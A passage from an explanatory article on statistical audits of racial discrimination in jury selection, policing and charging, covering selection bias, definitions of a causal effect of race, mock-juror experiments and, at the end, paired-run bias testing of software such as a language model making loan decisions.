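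Non-allowable features can still be used to adjust for confounding. Jackson and colleagues want to know how much of the gap would remain if doctors intensified treatment equally often for both groups, given the same initial blood pressure. To estimate this, they need the effect of treatment on blood pressure, which neighbourhood disadvantage may confound. The analyst therefore adjusts for neighbourhood disadvantage when estimating that effect, but not when measuring how unequal the groups are.

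For jury strikes, an auditor might treat being the defendant's cousin as allowable and living in the defendant's neighbourhood as non-allowable. Close questioning could take the place of treatment, so the auditor would estimate how much the strike gap would shrink if prosecutors questioned Black jurors as little as similar white ones. The method doesn't determine which features are fair. Sometimes the law does, as in Washington, where distrust of the police is a presumptively invalid reason for a strike. Otherwise the auditor has to defend the list of allowable features, but readers can at least see it and recalculate the gap with a different one.

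### Selection into the record

An audit of strikes covers only the people still in the pool when the strikes began. In Mississippi, 57% of the people whom judges and lawyers removed for cause were Black, compared with 39% of the original pool. Craft's counts imply that this stage removed about 29% of Black and 14% of white potential jurors. The pool was 35% Black when the prosecution began its strikes and 21% Black when it finished. The two stages together removed about 63% of Black potential jurors and 23% of white ones.

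Removals for cause may have been proper, and the strike rates don't show whether they were. But unfair selection at one stage can also distort the comparison at the next. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows this for police records, which list the people officers stopped but omit those they saw and did not stop.

Suppose officers encounter 300 Black and 300 white people, of whom 100 in each group are committing a serious offence. Officers stop all the serious offenders and use force on 30% of the Black offenders and 20% of the white offenders. They also stop the other 200 Black people, using force on 5% of them, but do not stop the other 200 white people. The records show force in 40 of 300 stops of Black people (13%) and in 20 of 100 stops of white people (20%). Officers used force on twice as many Black people as white people in the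 same number of encounters, but the rates per stop make it look as if they treat white people more harshly.

Adjusting for the seriousness of the offence would solve the problem in this example, but Knox and colleagues argue that real records lack much of the relevant information, such as how threatened an officer felt. They instead assume that a certain share of the stops of Black and Hispanic people would not have happened to white people, and use that share to estimate how much of the use of force is due to discrimination. For New York between 2003 and 2013, an analysis that ignores selection would attribute 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic people to discrimination, compared with 39% after correction. The corrected estimate depends on the assumed share and on the assumption that officers never stop someone only because the person is white.

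*A Causal Framework* replies that selection is less damaging when different people make the two decisions. An auditor can study the decisions of a prosecutor who reads arrest reports, even if the arrests were discriminatory, provided the auditor has everything the prosecutor read. The remaining problem is ordinary omitted-variable bias. The paper adds that an audit has no natural starting point. It could begin with the arrest, the stop or the decision to patrol a neighbourhood, and the choice determines which part of the discrimination it measures.

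Jury selection is closer to this case than police force is, because a judge rules on removals for cause. It doesn't fit perfectly, since the lawyers' questions influence the judge's rulings. If judges removed Black jurors on weaker grounds than white jurors, the remaining Black jurors would probably be more acceptable to prosecutors than white jurors with the same recorded answers. The gap in strike rates would then understate the effect of race.

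#### The 2026 analysis of police force

*Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026) identifies a second weakness in the police studies. Even with a complete list of encounters, the comparison assumes that every encounter within the same patrol setting is equally likely to involve a minority civilian. This assumption fails if officers who readily use force spend more of their time on blocks with more minority residents. Officers would then use force on minority civilians more often, even if each officer would have treated a white person in the same encounter identically.

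The three researchers vary both assumptions together. They choose a level of discrimination in stops and use it to account for the encounters missing from the New York records. They then let the odds that an encounter involves a minority civilian differ by up to a factor Γ between encounters in the same setting. They find a substantial racial disparity in force at plausible levels of discrimination in stops. But small departures from equal odds undo the conclusion that discrimination in the use of force explains this disparity. Census data on the racial makeup of patrol areas rule out few of these departures. Leavitt and colleagues stress that their analysis shows what such departures would imply, not that the departures occur.

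The jury record allows a comparison of jurors within each trial, as in the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. This avoids the problem because the same prosecution team decides on every juror in a trial.

### Whether race can be a cause

Many statisticians doubt that "if the juror had been white" is a clear idea. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that something has a causal effect to estimate only if it could be manipulated, as when a doctor gives or withholds a drug. Nobody can assign a person's race, so by his argument race has no such effect.

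James Greiner and Donald Rubin (2011) proposed studying the effect of someone else's perception of a person's race at a particular moment, rather than the effect of the person's race itself. An experimenter can change that perception, for instance by replacing "white" with "Black" in an arrest report. This approach, which *A Causal Framework* follows, works well for a prosecutor who reads files. It works less well for a prosecutor who watches a juror walk in, speak and react to questions, because there is no single word to replace.

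Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) describe race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of parts such as skin tone, dialect and clothing, and ask researchers to specify which parts they mean. Knox and colleagues consider all the parts together. They imagine replacing the person in an encounter with someone of another race, while the place, the time and any criminal activity stay the same.

An auditor using the narrow definition, perceived race alone, should hold a juror's manner fixed, but one using the broad definition, the whole bundle, should let manner vary because it may be part of what changes with race. The experts' disagreement about body language in *State v. Bacote* was partly about this choice. Fan Li's objection makes sense under the narrow definition, and Nandita Mitra and Jason Roy's reply makes sense under the broad one.

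Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor, objected in 2019 to the whole counterfactual approach. She argued that an analyst can't change a person's race and leave the rest of their life unchanged, because being Black in America consists partly of social facts, such as where people live and how the police treat them. Studies of discrimination hold many of these facts fixed as "other features". If she is right, a white juror with the same neighbours and relatives accused of crimes as a typical Black juror in Mississippi is not simply the same juror with a different race. On this view, deciding whether someone has suffered discrimination requires an account of what race is and what counts as fair treatment, and a statistical comparison can't supply either.

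Defenders of the counterfactual approach respond by narrowing their claim. *A Causal Framework* examines what one decision-maker added at one point, which courts and agencies often need to know. It does not try to measure every effect that race has had on a person, and treats criminal histories, for example, as the product of longer-running discrimination that it leaves aside. Leavitt and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of changing race and nothing else is contested, but reply that defining a comparison and estimating it are separate tasks, and that selection and uneven encounters cause problems under any definition.

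These replies justify the statistical work, but they don't answer a large part of Kohler-Hausmann's objection. An auditor still has to decide which facts to hold fixed, which involves a judgment about fairness. For an audit under *Batson*, the law settles much of that decision, because the legal question is whether the prosecutor would have accepted a white juror who gave the same answers. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this question for a single prospective juror, Carolyn Wright, by comparing her with the white jurors the State had accepted.

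The record also has to contain the relevant classification of race. The New York data give the officer's classification, which Leavitt and colleagues treat as a stand-in for the civilian's racial status. In Mississippi, the letter indicating race beside a juror's name came from a judge or court reporter, so it records neither the juror's own answer nor the prosecutor's impression. These three classifications will usually agree, and occasional errors would be more likely to shrink the measured gap than to create one.

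### Applying the conditions to the sparse model and the tree

Dunn and Zhuo's regression includes two features that depend on the juror's race and adjusts for nine others. Its race coefficients measure an effect of race only if Black and white jurors who match on those nine features were also alike in everything else that prosecutors took into account. That is harder to believe for nine features than for Guo's 120, especially since the software chose the nine for predicting strikes and may have dropped confounders. The tree requires an even stronger assumption, because jurors in its largest leaf match on only four answers.

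A lack of overlap is easier to see in the tree than in the regression. Nearly all the jurors in the leaf for accused jurors were Black, for example, but the regression produces an odds ratio for such jurors however few white counterparts they have.

Both methods are vulnerable to unequal questioning because they tend to select features that predict strikes well. A tree grown without race on the invented record of 200 jurors would split on accused relatives and produce a leaf where the prosecutor struck everyone. That leaf would show no racial gap, even though he had chosen whom to strike by race. The two leaves of the Mississippi tree that have no significant racial gap, those for accused jurors and for jurors who hesitated about the death penalty, look similar. Prosecutors may have had good reasons for their strikes in both groups, but unequal questioning could also have contributed to this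 pattern, and it could make the coefficient for race in the regression too small.

Neither model covers jurors removed for cause, although the 89 trials with transcripts include enough of them to fit a separate regression and tree for that stage. These would show whether Black jurors were more likely to be removed for cause than white jurors who gave similar answers.

Unequal questioning has a different effect in the leaf of jurors with none of the tree's four features. Some white jurors may be there only because nobody asked about their relatives, while Black jurors who faced more questions are there because their answers revealed none of these features. This would tend to make the gap in the leaf smaller than the true effect, as in the invented record, where the gap among jurors without an accused relative on file was 31 points instead of 40. Over-adjustment therefore can't easily explain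 why prosecutors struck Black jurors in this leaf significantly more often, but an unrecorded trait that was more common among those Black jurors still could.

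## Experiments that change race and keep the rest fixed

An experiment can rule out the kind of unrecorded trait that might explain the racial gaps in the Mississippi record. The researchers write the jurors' profiles themselves, so they know everything participants learn about each juror. They randomly assign participants to see the same profile with either a Black juror or a white one. The two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so the juror's race must have caused any systematic difference in their strikes.

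### Sommers and Norton's two jurors

Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, asked college students, law students and practising lawyers to play the prosecutor in the trial of a Black man for robbery and aggravated assault. Each participant had one peremptory strike left and had to use it on one of two male prospective jurors. One was a 43-year-old journalist who had written about police misconduct. The other was a 40-year-old advertising executive who was sceptical of statistics, which mattered because the prosecution relied heavily on DNA evidence. Some participants read that the journalist was Black and the executive white, and the others read the reverse.

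| | Struck the journalist | Struck the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Black journalist, white executive | 77% | 23% |
| White journalist, Black executive | 53% | 47% |

Morrison's *Negotiating peremptory challenges* quotes these rates as two separate 24-point racial gaps, one for each profile. But participants had to strike one of the two men, so each row adds to 100% and the second gap follows from the first. Averaged over the two versions, participants struck the Black juror 62% of the time and the white juror 38% of the time.

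These 24 points are not comparable with the 36- or 37-point gap that the matching and doubly robust studies found in Mississippi, because swapping the profiles changes the race of both jurors at once. A real prosecutor can also accept both jurors.

*Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Race-Based Peremptory Challenges* (Kennard, 2011) describes a later sample of 171 prosecutors as six times as large as the original group of practising lawyers, which implies that the original had about 28. With 14 lawyers in each version, a gap of 24 points would have a margin of error of about 34 points. *Racial Bias in Jury Selection is Common Yet Denied, Study Finds* (2007), a summary from the time, reports that all three groups struck Black jurors more often. The evidence about lawyers therefore depends heavily on the fact that they behaved like the students.

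### Reasons that change with race

Sommers and Norton asked participants to explain their choice. Participants rarely mentioned race, and 96% said their main reason was either the journalist's familiarity with police misconduct or the executive's doubts about statistics.

The strike rates show that many of these explanations were incomplete at best. Some participants would have struck the Black juror in either version, so the trait they cited did not decide which man they struck. Leaving sampling error aside, at least 77 − 53 = 24% of participants would have done this, and the share could be as high as 47%. Only 4% gave a main reason other than the two traits, so at least 20% of participants made a choice that depended on race and explained it by one of those traits.

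The experiment cannot show whether participants were hiding the real reason or did not know it. Sommers and Norton think people can explain their behaviour convincingly without being aware of what influenced it. Morrison adds that a lawyer who is aware of the influence has a further motive to hide it, because a lawyer who admitted it would lose the strike.

An audit that takes stated reasons at face value would miss this effect. Suppose 200 people take part, 100 in each version, and strike jurors at the rates in the table. They would strike 124 Black jurors and 76 white ones, nearly always giving a sensible race-neutral reason. If an auditor adds a column for the stated reason, it will have an entry for every struck juror and be blank for the rest. That column predicts the strikes perfectly, so a sparse regression or a tree would select it first, and adding race would not improve the predictions.

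This problem does not arise if the auditor knows the traits of every juror, including those whom nobody struck. Comparing Black and white journalists then gives 77% and 53%, and the effect of race is visible again. The Mississippi reporters coded answers from transcripts for both struck and accepted jurors, which is a strength of their record, although unequal questioning could still have affected the answers.

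Impressions are harder to check. Morrison quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall's warning in *Batson* that conscious or unconscious racism may lead a prosecutor to see a Black juror as "sullen" or "distant" but not a white juror who behaved identically. This supports Mitra and Roy's objection to adjusting for impressions. Courts have nevertheless accepted such impressions as reasons for a strike. Kennard cites a study of 184 federal appeals involving *Batson* challenges between 2002 and 2006, in which lawyers gave race-neutral explanations in more than three-quarters of the cases and the courts accepted 79% of these. Body language was among the acceptable reasons.

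### Other experiments and a contrary result

In a 1991 experiment summarised by O'Brien and Grosso, Norbert Kerr and colleagues showed lawyers videotaped questioning of mock jurors and asked whom they would strike. Lawyers acting as prosecutors were "far more likely" to strike Black jurors than others. O'Brien and Grosso give no rates and do not say whether the experiment swapped the jurors' races, so differences in what the jurors said or how they behaved may have contributed to the result.

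*Racial Bias in Jury Selection Hurts Mock Jurors, Not Just Defendants* (Abramowitz and Douglass, 2023) asked 298 people to choose between a Black and a white juror in a case with a Black defendant. Participants excluded the Black juror more often and gave race-neutral reasons. The abstract does not give the size of the effect. Abramowitz's thesis, *The Influence of Racial Bias on Jury Selection*, appears to describe the same experiment with 336 participants, and it describes them as only "slightly more likely" to exclude the Black juror.

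Kennard's experiment is the most important check on Sommers and Norton because all 171 participants were working prosecutors. They had seven years of experience on average and had questioned jurors in about 43 trials. Kennard used similar profiles of a journalist and an advertising executive, again with a Black defendant. Before they chose, Kennard warned some prosecutors that *Batson* prohibits strikes based on race.

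| | Struck the journalist when he was Black | Struck the journalist when he was white |
|---|---|---|
| Sommers and Norton | 77% | 53% |
| Kennard, no warning | 55% | 82% |
| Kennard, with warning | 78% | 78% |

Without a warning, race had about as large an effect as in the earlier experiment, but in the opposite direction. The 27-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Kennard suggests the prosecutors may have overcorrected for a bias they knew about, perhaps because the U.S. Supreme Court had recently ruled against prosecutors in two prominent *Batson* cases. They may also have guessed what the study was about, although Kennard did not tell them. The materials also differed between the experiments, since the crime was now an assault in a school locker room and the journalist wrote about criminal trials instead of police misconduct.

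The finding about reasons replicated better than the direction of the effect. In Kennard's study, 15% of prosecutors mentioned the juror's race in their explanations, but none gave it as a reason for the strike.

Kennard also tried to find out why race matters. One experiment used a case summary that emphasised racial tension, which might make prosecutors correct for prejudice they had not noticed, but the summary had no significant effect on the racial gap. In a second experiment, which varied the race of the defendant and the victim, Kennard found no evidence that prosecutors acted on a belief that jurors favour defendants of their own race, and some evidence that they relied on stereotypes about Black and white jurors' attitudes to the law. This fits poorly with Mitra and Roy's finding that the gap in North Carolina was wider for Black defendants.

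The evidence on warnings is mixed. In both Kennard's experiment and Abramowitz and Douglass's, the effect of race disappeared when participants received a warning. But Kennard also describes an experiment by Norton, Sommers and Brauner (2007) in which students playing a prosecutor struck a female prospective juror more often than a male one. Telling them that the law forbids strikes based on gender did not change this, and it made them better at giving gender-neutral explanations.

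### What a mock strike shows about a real one

Unlike a decision record, these experiments can show that race alone changed some choices. The participants knew only the two jurors' profiles, so unrecorded hostility could not explain the gap. Nobody had removed jurors for cause beforehand, and no one could question the Black juror more closely in search of a reason.

The drawback, as O'Brien and Grosso point out, is that the decision is artificial. Participants read short profiles, had to strike someone and faced no consequences. The results are averages over volunteers, and the conflict between Kennard's result and the earlier one shows how much such an average can depend on who takes part and what they read. These experiments can't establish why Doug Evans struck a particular juror, or how often prosecutors in his district struck jurors because of race. They do make a racial explanation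 of the Mississippi gap more plausible, and they give a judge good reason not to treat a sensible explanation for a strike as proof that race played no part.

### Choosing which people to compare

Researchers who use random assignment must still decide which Black and white people to compare. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) gives the example of a prosecutor who decides whether to file charges after reading an arrest file, which lists the person's race, the neighbourhood of the arrest and any prior record. One experiment could compare a Black and a white person who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Another could compare a Black person arrested in Brownsville with a white person arrested on Manhattan's wealthy Upper East Side.

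Leavitt gives no charging rates, so the rates below are invented. The last two columns show how common each kind of file is among Black and white arrestees.

| Neighbourhood | Prior record | Charged if Black | Charged if white | Share of Black files | Share of white files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy | None | 25% | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| Wealthy | Extensive | 55% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Poor | None | 35% | 30% | 40% | 15% |
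| Poor | Extensive | 65% | 60% | 40% | 5% |

The all-else-equal effect compares the races within each row and then averages the differences, using the same weights for both. Here it is 5 points. What Leavitt calls the all-else-within-race effect instead averages the Black charging rates over the files typical of Black people and the white rates over the files typical of white people:

(0.10 × 25 + 0.10 × 55 + 0.40 × 35 + 0.40 × 65) − (0.60 × 20 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.15 × 30 + 0.05 × 60) = 48 − 29.5 = 18.5 points

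A mixed effect holds some features fixed and lets others vary with race. If the prior record stays fixed and the neighbourhood varies, the effect is 11 points. Race adds 5 points when both features are fixed. The neighbourhood adds another 6, because a poor neighbourhood adds 10 points and there is a 60-percentage-point difference in how often Black and white people's files come from one.

All three figures come from the same eight charging rates, so one experiment can estimate them all. Leavitt proves that the experiment only has to give every prosecutor the same chance of receiving each kind of file. If prosecutors in heavily policed areas received more files on Black people and also charged more readily, the comparison would mix differences between files with differences between prosecutors. The usual practice of pairing each race equally often with every neighbourhood and record isn't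 needed to avoid confounding, because the researcher can reweight the rows afterwards. If the researcher follows that practice and averages the results without reweighting, the average estimates the all-else-equal effect.

Choosing between the all-else-equal effect and the within-race effect can change a study's conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer a Hispanic candidate and found that the all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, while the within-race effect was clearly positive.

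Leavitt, replying to critics such as Kohler-Hausmann, calls every one of these quantities a causal effect of race, but they are not necessarily all discrimination. In the example, 7.5 of the 18.5 points arise because prosecutors charge people with long records more often, whatever their race. Whether that part is unfair depends on why the records differ and whether they should count. For jury strikes, *Batson* points to the all-else-equal effect, while Washington's list of presumptively invalid reasons points to a mixed effect.

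Researchers have less control when a file signals race only through a name, such as DeShawn or Connor. The name may also change what readers assume about the person's neighbourhood or record, and some readers may not infer a race from it at all. Suppose changing the name raises the charging rate by 4 points but changes the perceived race for only 80% of readers. The effect among those readers is then 4/0.80 = 5 points, provided that the name doesn't change the decisions of the other 20% and that nobody infers the opposite of the intended race. Those 5 points may still include the effects of other assumptions that changed along with perceived race.

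### Decisions made by software

When software makes the decision, an auditor can run the same case twice and change only the recorded race or the name. If the auditor starts each run afresh, the first does not affect the second, so the auditor can see what the software decides for the same case with each race. With a human decision, one of those two outcomes is always missing. In the following invented test, a language model decides on 1,000 loan applications, once with each race.

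| | Approved as Black | Rejected as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as white | 600 | 45 |
| Rejected as white | 15 | 340 |

The approval rate is 64.5% for the white versions and 61.5% for the Black versions, a gap of 3 points. Across the paired runs, 60 decisions changed, which can't be seen from the two rates alone. Of these, 45 favored the white version and 15 favored the Black version. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests.

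Language models often give different answers to the same input, so some of the 60 changes may not be due to race. The auditor should run each version of the application several times and count how often the decision changes between runs. Random variation would add changes in both directions without favouring one race.

Fitting a sparse regression to the model's decisions adds nothing to this test of whether the race entry matters, because the paired runs already measure the effect directly and the regression would only estimate it indirectly. An exact search for a short list of predictors might also leave out race despite a 3-point effect, because income and debt predict approval much better.

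A tree can still help find where the effect is concentrated if the auditor grows it on the change in each pair of decisions instead of on the decisions themselves. If most of the 45 losses fell among applicants with middling incomes and short credit histories, the auditor could write several hundred new applications of that kind and run each one with each race. This would remove two weaknesses of the Mississippi tree, because the auditor could make a leaf as large as necessary and test it on cases that were not used to grow the tree.

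Interpretable models can also help find proxies. Suppose the software ignores the race entry but rejects everyone from a largely Black neighbourhood. Changing only the race will never change a decision, so the all-else-equal effect is zero. A tree fitted to the decisions would probably split on neighbourhood, and the auditor could then rerun the same applications with a different neighbourhood to confirm that it caused the rejections. With human decision-makers, such a split is only a hypothesis, because a prosecutor can't pick the same jury again with one fact changed.
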